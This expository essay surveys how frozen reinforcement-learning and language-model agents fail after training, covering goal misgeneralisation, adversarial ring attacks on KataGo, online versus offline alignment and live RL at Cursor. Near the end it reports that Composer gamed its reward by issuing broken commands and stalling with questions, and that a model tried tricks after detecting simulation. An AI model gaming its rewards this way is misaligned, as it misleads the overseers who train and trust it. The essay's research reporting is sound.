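A frozen agent can also fail by not reacting to what happens during the test. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, demonstrate this with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must name its type. A wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the agent guesses again at the same picture. A right guess gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode.

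In one experiment, a DQN was trained to label a limited set of pictures. On new pictures it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer at every step, because neither the picture nor its estimates changed. Two modified versions scored better on the new pictures without further training. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried its answers in order from most to least likely. All three versions did equally well on the training pictures.

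Ghosh and colleagues explain this by comparing the agent to one that cannot see part of the state. The picture fully determines the answer, but after limited training, several rules for naming clothes fit everything the agent has seen, and it cannot tell which one is true. They model the test as a game in which each episode takes place in an environment drawn at random from those consistent with the training data, and the agent is not told which one. If the prior beliefs behind the draw are right, a policy's average return in this game equals its expected return in the test.

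The best policy for such a game generally uses memory, because each result helps to identify the environment. Suppose a new picture shows a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2, and there is no discounting. An agent that remembers its guesses tries "shirt" first, then "coat" if that was wrong, and makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. In one episode in five, an agent without memory that always picks the likelier answer never finishes. The best agent without memory guesses at random, in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities. It says "shirt" two times out of three and makes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 wrong guesses on average.

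When an agent is uncertain about its environment, its best action may be one that would be wrong if it knew the environment. In one example, a robot must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a map, which always worked in the training zoos, or look through the windows, which works 95% of the time anywhere. Training favours the map, but the robot should look through the windows if it would misread more than 5% of new maps.

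The agent in the guessing game probably overvalues its guesses, although Ghosh and colleagues report only returns. If play is perfect afterwards, a right guess is worth 0 and a wrong one −1, so the estimates learned in training lie between −1 and 0. Repeating a wrong answer forever is worth $-1/(1-\gamma)$, which is −10 for a discount factor of 0.9. If the estimates for new pictures also stay between −1 and 0, the agent greatly overvalues the wrong answer it keeps repeating.

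Ghosh and colleagues also tested a method on four Procgen games. They trained four policies on overlapping samples of the 200 training levels, penalised them for disagreeing, and combined them into one. The combined policy has no memory, but it acts more randomly where the four disagree. On new levels it beat PPO in three games and matched it in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO's test score fell during training until it was below that of the untrained policy, while the combined policy's score did not decline. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy can do arbitrarily badly if its randomness is unrelated to what the agent is unsure about.

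### A coin in the wrong place

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) examined the critic in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They use "goal misgeneralisation" for an agent that keeps its skills in a new environment but applies them to the wrong goal. The term does not cover an agent that has lost its skills, such as one that walks into walls.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes agents trained with PPO on CoinRun, where collecting the coin gave a reward of 10 and the coin always lay next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was moved to random places, the frozen agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

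The researchers tested what the critic valued by feeding it 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers did not compare the estimates with returns, but an agent that runs to an empty wall and stays there collects nothing, so a high estimate there is an overestimate. A level ends only when the agent dies, collects the coin or has taken 1,000 steps, so the agent could spend the rest of the episode at the wall.

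The actor did not simply pursue what the critic valued. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and continued to the right in all 114 cases. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor that followed that estimate would have stopped there or turned back. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to run right, both of which lead to the coin on the training levels.

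This is one of the few experiments that measured overvaluation in a frozen agent, and it only partly supports the claim that such agents fail because they act on overestimates. The critic's estimates were wrong in the new situation, but a frozen actor selects actions without using the critic, so correcting the estimates would not have changed its behaviour.

Three other experiments inferred the agent's goal from its behaviour alone.

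- In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent went to that corner after the researchers had moved the cheese.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, so it had learned the colour and not the shape.
- An agent that earned rewards for opening chests trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before it opened the last chests, although it could not use half of them.

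The keys example resembles a case where a value estimate was right in training but became an overestimate when the mazes changed. Keys were scarce in the training mazes, so each one was worth fetching. When chests were scarce instead, extra keys were worth nothing, and fetching them delayed the reward.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to tell a wrong goal from a loss of skill without looking inside the agent. They compare how probable the agent's path is if it is pursuing a goal, averaged over possible goals, with how probable it is if the agent is following an arbitrary fixed rule. If the first is higher and the reward is low, they class the failure as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, the method gave a 99.99% probability that a policy heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and about 7% for a policy that had memorised a path and got stuck. The method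 is difficult to apply to larger environments because they have too many possible goals.

### Small additions to the training levels

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Randomising 2% of the levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past the coin in the test, and randomising more reduced it further. In those levels, running to the end brought no reward unless the agent happened to touch the coin, so training could correct the wrong goal before the researchers froze the agent.

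*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another version of the CoinRun experiment, in which coins appeared anywhere in the last fifth of each training level. The agent then collected coins anywhere in a level. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large. The amount of variation an agent needs therefore differs between games, and designers must also know what to vary.

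An agent may also be able to learn the right goal after training without new rewards. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about the same game, a standard agent and one using a method called ACE trained on levels with the coin at the end. The ACE agent then kept learning in the changed levels without reward information, and it generalised to the coin. It was not frozen, because its parameters changed, but it also did not correct itself from the outcomes of its own actions.

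### Value estimates chosen by the experimenters

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, chose the value estimates, whereas the CoinRun researchers could only observe what the critic had learned. In their task, a robot arm with two joints has to bring its hand to the centre of a circle. In training, the arm's shoulder is at one of four points on the circle, 90 degrees apart. In the test, the shoulder can be anywhere on the circle.

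A network learned to reproduce value targets that were all at or below the true values, as cautious offline methods intend. In one version, a state and its rotated copy had the same targets. In the other, the amount by which the targets fell below the true values differed between the four positions. Both sets of targets still ranked a best action first in every training state.

The researchers prove that with symmetric targets, the amount of caution does not matter. A very wide network chooses the best actions in new positions with high probability if the targets for good and bad actions differ enough. They also construct cases in which slightly cautious but asymmetric targets give much worse results than extremely cautious symmetric ones.

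The prediction held in this arm, which used networks of ordinary size. Across 50 training runs for each setting, once caution passed a certain level, the symmetric version's return stayed close to the best possible, even when the targets were too low by ten times the highest available return. The asymmetric version never did better than the symmetric one, and it got worse as the targets became more cautious.

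These agents failed in new positions although none of their training targets was too high. Success also did not require accurate estimates, since the symmetric targets could be far too low. Weltevrede and colleagues measured only returns, so the network may still have overvalued some actions in new positions. But the test shows that a frozen agent can fail later without any overestimates in training.

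Two standard offline methods, CQL and implicit Q-learning, also did better on the arm when trained with rotated copies of the data. The gain was largest when the copies served only to make the policy act consistently across rotations, while the critic trained on the original data.

### Which part of the situation changes

A test result for one kind of change may not hold for another. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five things that can change after training: where episodes start, what the agent observes, how its chosen actions are carried out, how the environment responds, and what earns a reward. For the hospital robot, these might be a new charging station, a dirty camera, a worn wheel, a heavier door and a new delivery target.

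Their review of published benchmark results found that the ranking of methods depends on which of these changes occurs, and that no method is best under all of them. None of the studies they selected for closer comparison tested a change in what the agent observes or in how its actions are carried out. They also ran their own tests in a grid world with DQN, PPO and a third algorithm. The ranking varied there too, but the agents could keep learning after the change, so the tests measured recovery as well as the initial loss.

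A frozen agent's success in one kind of unfamiliar situation may not carry over to another. An agent that handles new layouts in the Procgen games may still fail if its controls respond differently, and neither test shows how it would perform against a new opponent.

### A superhuman Go program and its blind spot

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. Its network proposes moves and estimates the probability of winning, and it learned these estimates from the results of games against itself. During play it also searches ahead, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

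Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze KataGo and trained another program to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. It trained only on its own moves in games against the frozen program, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than to play Go well, and amateurs can beat the adversary.

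An early adversary won by inducing KataGo to pass too soon when KataGo played without search. After the researchers added a rule against premature passing, that adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary, which lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and captures the whole group.

The researchers measured overvaluation directly by recording KataGo's win estimate at every turn. In the games it lost, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. The researchers also measured the prediction error, the negative logarithm of the probability KataGo gave to the actual result. A 99% forecast of a win has an error of 4.6 if the program loses, compared with 0.69 for an even forecast. KataGo's average error stayed well above its normal level until about 40 to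 50 moves before the end. The adversary's estimates moved more slowly and were less confident.

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting. With more search, it still lost 82% of 50 games at one million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

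The error also persisted from game to game. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The strategy also worked against other Go programs, although the adversary, which was trained only against KataGo, beat two of them in 6.1% and 3.5% of games.

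### Why self-play did not correct the estimate

KataGo's training met most of the conditions for self-correction because the program played, observed who won, and trained its win estimates on the results. It still kept a large overestimate, possibly because Go is a two-player game.

Suppose KataGo owns a ring-shaped group that an opponent could capture, but its network estimates the owner's chance of winning at 99%. In self-play, the opponent uses the same network, so it estimates its own chance at 1%. It therefore undervalues attacking the ring, and because agents rarely try options they undervalue, it plays elsewhere. The owner goes on to win, which confirms the 99% estimate. The correction would have to come from a player that did not share the error.

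Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, reach a similar conclusion by elimination. They suspected that KataGo's convolutional network might be at fault, so they trained a professional-strength Go program that used a vision transformer instead. Ring attacks beat it too. They name self-play as a likely remaining cause, because playing only against an identical opponent may discourage exploration. They did not test this by training a program against varied opponents.

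The adversary chose these positions because KataGo misjudged them. The experiments therefore show that a frozen agent trained online can keep severe overestimates, but not how often they would arise in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before, although many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019.

### What further training repaired

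In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. KataGo had not reached such positions by itself. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even though KataGo used only 32 visits per move.

The repair did not work against variants of the attack. Researchers kept training the adversary against newer versions of KataGo, and each time the adversary learned to win again.

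| KataGo version | Adversary | Visits per move by KataGo | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no training on ring positions | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original ring attack | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |

The December 2023 and 2024 results come from Tseng and colleagues, and the other 2022 and 2023 results come from Wang and colleagues. Rows with different numbers of visits are not directly comparable, because more search makes KataGo harder to beat. The December 2023 version also had a weakness unrelated to rings. Another adversary induced it to give away two stones for no benefit and won 91% of games at 512 visits, though this attack worked less well against deeper search.

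Tseng and colleagues then tried a more thorough repair, alternating for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against a frozen copy of the adversary, and the rest were self-play. KataGo quickly learned to beat that adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it remained resistant to the earlier ones.

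This is close to a comparison of a frozen agent and a learning one on repeated encounters with the same problem. The frozen version kept losing, while the version that trained on the games soon stopped losing. But an adversary trained separately against the final version, with less than 5% of the computing power used to train that version, won 81% of games at 512 visits. It also used a ring, of a slightly different shape. Humans who understand the original attack can defend against such variants just as easily, whereas KataGo's estimates did not generalise smoothly from one variant to the next.

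Deeper search made the final version harder to exploit, and Wang and colleagues think much more training of this kind could plausibly make attacks impractical to find. Tseng and colleagues judge their repairs mainly by win rates. Their results show that the later versions still made losing mistakes, but the win estimates above 99% were measured on the 2022 network.

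## Language-model agents after release

KataGo kept losing to the original ring attack until its developers released a new network. Companies that sell language-model agents also correct errors mostly by releasing new networks. A language model is a network that produces text piece by piece. It becomes an agent when software carries out the commands it writes, such as searching the web or editing a file, and returns the results to it.

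Jain (2025) writes in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that most providers train on static datasets or pay people to label data, and give users a new model only every few months. Between releases the model's weights stay fixed, but its input changes. During a session, the software adds each command and its result to the context, the text the model reads before writing its next step. Some systems also keep a memory across sessions. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes one in which a program retrieves records of similar past tasks, with their outcomes, and inserts them into the model's instructions. Context and memory change what the model reads, but only a new version changes how it responds to the same text.

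### What "overvalued" means without a critic

Developers often train these models with policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of outputs that earned more reward. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. If four answers to a maths problem earn 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.75. Training raises the probability of the three correct answers, which each have an advantage of 0.25, and lowers that of the wrong one, which has −0.75. GRPO uses no critic. PPO uses one in training, but the released model, like most deployed actors, runs without it.

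"Overvalued" here therefore has to mean that the model has learned to prefer an approach that now earns less reward than it did in training. Jain gives a simple reward that can illustrate this. It is for Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit in the Cursor code editor. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$.

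Suppose users accepted a certain kind of suggestion 40% of the time during training, for an average reward of 0.15. A new version of a software library then makes the suggestion wrong, and acceptance falls to 10%. The average reward for showing it is now −0.15, but a frozen model keeps showing it.

A model can also learn such a preference by imitating text, without any reward. An agent's persistence with a failing approach is therefore not necessarily evidence of faulty reward training.

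### Training on old answers and on new ones

Developers choose between offline and online learning before release. They collect pairs of answers and ask people which is better. An offline method trains the language model directly on these comparisons. An online method first trains a reward model to predict people's choices, then has the language model write new answers and trains it on the reward model's scores.

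In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline alignment using the same loss function, which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. A model with 11 billion parameters replaced human judges, so the researchers could always check the "true" preference. They trained models with 770 million parameters and compared results at equal KL divergence, a measure of how far training has moved a model from its starting point.

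On all four datasets, both kinds of model improved at first and then got worse as they moved further away. The online models generally did better at the same distance, and their best results were also better. Their advantage is more surprising here than in a game, where the agent that acts receives true rewards. The reward model learned from the same comparisons as the offline method, so the online learner had no extra information about what the judge preferred, although it did receive scores for the answers it was currently giving.

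Tang and colleagues also adapted the tandem experiment. They saved all the answers and verdicts from an online run, shuffled them, and trained an offline model on them from the same starting point. The offline model's data had the same coverage as the online run's, but the model hardly improved except on one dataset of chat conversations. Answers from fully trained online models did not help much either, but data similar to the starting model's own output did.

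Offline training made the models better at telling which of two logged answers was preferred, with an accuracy of 60–70%, but they still wrote worse answers than the online models. The logged winning answers also became less likely during training, which can happen even as the models get better at telling winners from losers. Suppose the winning and losing answers each start with a probability of 0.10, and training lowers them to 0.08 and 0.02. The winner is now four times as likely as the loser, which lowers the loss, but a total probability of 0.10 has moved to other answers that nobody has compared. An online learner would write some of those answers and get a score for them.

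*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar comparison on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and varied how often the model wrote new answers. In the instruction-following task, a fixed reward model ranked the answers, and another language model judged the final results. In the maths task, a program checked each answer.

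| Training method | New answers | Win rate, instruction following (%) | Accuracy, maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 81.6 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | Every update | 83.1 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | Every update | 75.2 | 58.1 |

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's gain in both tasks. In maths, refreshing the new answers every 100 updates gave 58.9%, so they did not have to be completely up to date.

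The gap between online and offline training also depends on how many outputs the scorer can check. In *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026), which trains models that predict protein structures, online and offline DPO did equally well with 100 scored samples. With 1,000, the online version reached a similarity score of 0.708 on its test protein, while the offline version stayed between 0.55 and 0.57.

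Online training costs more, and *OffSeeker* (2026) argues for an offline alternative for web research agents. The starting model attempts each task several times, and a program pairs its two best attempts with its two worst, giving about 21,000 pairs across all tasks. Tang and colleagues found that offline training works best on data from the model itself, as these are, but the data are not updated as the model changes.

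Online preference training can only use what the model produces, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out. An approach that the model never tries gets no score, just as a greedy bandit agent never learns that it undervalues an arm it doesn't pull.

### Errors in the reward model

Online training corrects the language model's preferences only as far as the reward model is right. Developers usually fit a reward model $r$ so that the probability of a person preferring answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ is

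$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives an extra point to replies that begin with "Okay", because a few well-liked replies in its data happened to do so. It then predicts that people would choose such a reply over an otherwise identical one 73% of the time. In the original data this hardly matters, since few replies begin that way. But training on the reward model's scores makes them common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the general problem: the trained policy may favour outputs that were rare or absent in the comparisons, so accuracy on the comparisons does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards. Tang and colleagues measured the effect, and their reward models became less accurate as the online model moved away from the original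 data.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a counsellor's replies, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward score rose throughout training, but the score on a separate benchmark for mental health support peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a second task, short-story writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic".

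Their remedy is to have another language model read samples of the output every five training steps and describe any bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. A judge model then subtracts half a point for each habit it finds in a reply. With these penalties, the counselling model finished at 3.80. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmark, but a different judge ranked the two final versions in the same order.

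Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They retrained it on about 30,000 original pairs and about 15,000 new ones in which the worse reply showed one of the discovered habits. The language model exploited the retrained reward model as well, mostly in new ways. The preferred replies in the new pairs had to be free of the habits and score in the top quarter under the old reward model. They collected no new human judgements for these pairs, so any undiscovered bias in the old model could carry over.

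Fresh labels can correct the reward model. The current language model writes pairs of answers, people compare them, and developers retrain the reward model on the results. If people choose "Okay" replies only half the time, retraining removes the extra point the reward model gave them. This is self-correction in which people supply the outcome. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes it as effective but expensive and slow.

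*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulates four rounds of iterated RLHF, with a large reward model as the labeller and a small language model as the learner. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. Models that had moved far from their starting point scored below zero on the labeller's scale after the first round, but models at the same distance scored above zero after the fourth. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

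The most reliable version reset the language model to its original parameters at the start of each round and trained it using a reward model that had learned from all the comparisons so far. When training instead continued from the previous round's model, a model that had already over-optimised did not recover, and its average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, or less variety in the model's answers. When a model's answers are always nearly the same, they provide little data on better ones.

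Developers can also reuse the old labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) regularly retrains the reward model with more weight on answers that the current language model is likely to write, which improved results in summarisation and chat. But as with extrapolation error, reweighting cannot help with answers missing from the labelled data.

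### Whether context can replace updating

An agent with fixed weights could still change its approach by reading about its own failures in its context. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested this with bandit problems. They described five buttons to GPT-4, showed it the result of every earlier press, and asked it to choose the next. The best button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%.

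In more than 60% of 20 runs of 500 rounds each, GPT-4 with the basic prompt stopped choosing the best button early on and never returned to it. It lost an average of 0.2 payoffs per round this way, or nearly 100 in a run. GPT-4 behaved like a greedy agent after a few unlucky results. It had every outcome in its context, so its failure came from how it used the information.

The researchers tried three models and many prompts, and only one combination explored well. It was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted at the need to explore, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and replaced the list of results with the number of presses and average payoff of each button. Without that summary, the same prompt failed. A program can easily compute such averages for five buttons, but when an agent is repairing software, it is much harder to decide what to average.

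These models date from 2023, but later ones have similar problems. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple programs that first explore and then exploit what they have found beat language models on every task. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models that write out their reasoning mentioned exploring in 92% of cases. The strength of this stated intention did not correlate with the novelty of their choices on two of three measures, and correlated only weakly on the third. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that models' expectations about the meaning of the options also bias their exploration.

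Bandit tests mostly reveal undervalued options that a model abandons too early. Studies of agents that repeat failing actions come closer to overvaluation:

- *OdysseyArena* (2026) classifies 47 failed attempts by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 38, the agent explored too little. In 13, it kept repeating invalid actions although the environment told it explicitly that they had failed. An attempt could have several faults, and the figures do not include successful attempts, so they do not show how often agents get stuck overall.
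- *TIDE* (2026) measures the share of an agent's behaviour that consists of loops of failing actions. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, it was 32% on a grid game. Larger models in the same family looped less.
- *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) reports that repeated actions go together with failure in agents that repair software. Hard tasks may cause both.

In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a language model controlling a robot arm had to open a box by moving its joints in the right order. When a joint did not move, the observation did not change, and the model often repeated a cycle of three or more moves. The DQN in the guessing game got stuck in a similar way, giving the same wrong label to the same picture forever. But the language model eventually broke out of its loops, often after using up much of its limited number of moves.

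*Align While Search* (2025) provides the clearest case of a preference that no longer works. An agent had to find an object in a household whose layout changed between runs. Only 21% of GPT-4o-mini's action sequences were distinct. Further training on expert demonstrations did not solve the problem, and most of the trained agent's failures came from repeating search patterns it had learned in training.

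The strongest recent models loop less visibly but still search too little. *RoboQuest* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on physical tasks that required finding hidden information. The models failed in most episodes, although they reliably carried out the physical actions when given that information. Missing evidence accounted for 43%, 43% and 46% of their failures respectively. The causes of failure vary greatly by task. In *Explore Before Committing* (2026), choosing the wrong search direction caused about 78% of failures on one set of web research questions and about 6% on another.

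### What lasts beyond the session

Even when an agent corrects itself within the context, the correction is lost when the session ends, as the hospital robot's was when its memory cleared. Suppose a software tool changes so that an agent's preferred command always fails, and the agent switches to another command after two failures. If people start 50,000 sessions a day that need this tool, the agents will make 100,000 failed attempts a day until the next release.

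A memory for each user would limit this failure to the user's first session, and a shared memory could prevent nearly all of it. But a memory helps only if it records that the command failed, the software retrieves the record at the right moment, and the model acts on it. A record of a failed attempt also contains the failing commands, which the model may copy. The full title of *More Memory, Worse Agents* includes the term "error reproduction". The paper describes both raw records and memories in which a language model has condensed past attempts into patterns to imitate, strategies, or rules about what to avoid.

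As with the thousand hospital robots, agents that share weights make the same mistake everywhere, and changing the software around the model does not help much. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares coding agents and finds that the underlying model determines both their success and their strategy, while the design of the surrounding software makes a superficial difference that shrinks as models improve.

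Copies with the same weights do not always act alike, because the software usually picks each piece of text at random according to the model's probabilities. *Explore Before Committing* compared five attempts at each question and found that the searches varied more on questions where the main difficulty was choosing a direction. Because the copies share the same probabilities, a majority vote can make a common failure more likely. If each copy takes a failing approach 70% of the time, a vote among three raises the chance of failure to 78%.

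### Learning from live users

A few products come closer to online learning. Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, and users' responses to its suggestions are the training signal. Jain explains the update with the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\; a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\; R(s,a)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the suggestion, and $R$ is the reward for the user's response. The formula is valid only if the suggestions come from the policy that the developers are updating, so Cursor has to release the new version to users after each update. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

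According to Jain, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all the improvement came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected, which is the change self-correction should produce. The reward does less to correct the opposite error, withholding suggestions that users would have accepted, because a withheld suggestion earns 0 either way.

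Acceptance is also an imperfect signal. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that GitHub originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate for Copilot, and that focusing heavily on this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also optimises for how much suggested text users keep. Jain says that Cursor's actual reward accounts for the size of a suggestion.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. The company turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates all the weights, tests for regressions, and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. In comparisons between groups of users, edits by Composer 1.5 stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response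 time fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without margins of error.

Composer also learned to exploit the reward in two ways:

1. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures.
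2. Part of the reward came from the edits that Composer made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed this and changed the reward.

In the first case, one condition for self-correction was missing because the training program did not observe the outcome. In the second, the program observed the outcome but rewarded the wrong thing. More updates would have strengthened both habits, and people had to find and fix them.

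In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2 says that the model can sometimes tell it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward. This is one reason to train on live use. Jackson and colleagues give another, arguing that such tricks are harder to hide from real users than in simulations because a user who wants working code will object.

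Users can only object to what they notice, though. Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a security flaw that someone finds months later does not affect the reward.

Outside reports do not isolate the effect of live training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 rivals Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a much lower price, but Composer 2.5 builds on Kimi K2.5, an open model from another company, so the comparison does not show how much live training contributed. A direct test would give some users the regularly updated model and others a copy frozen at the start of the test, then compare their results over several months.
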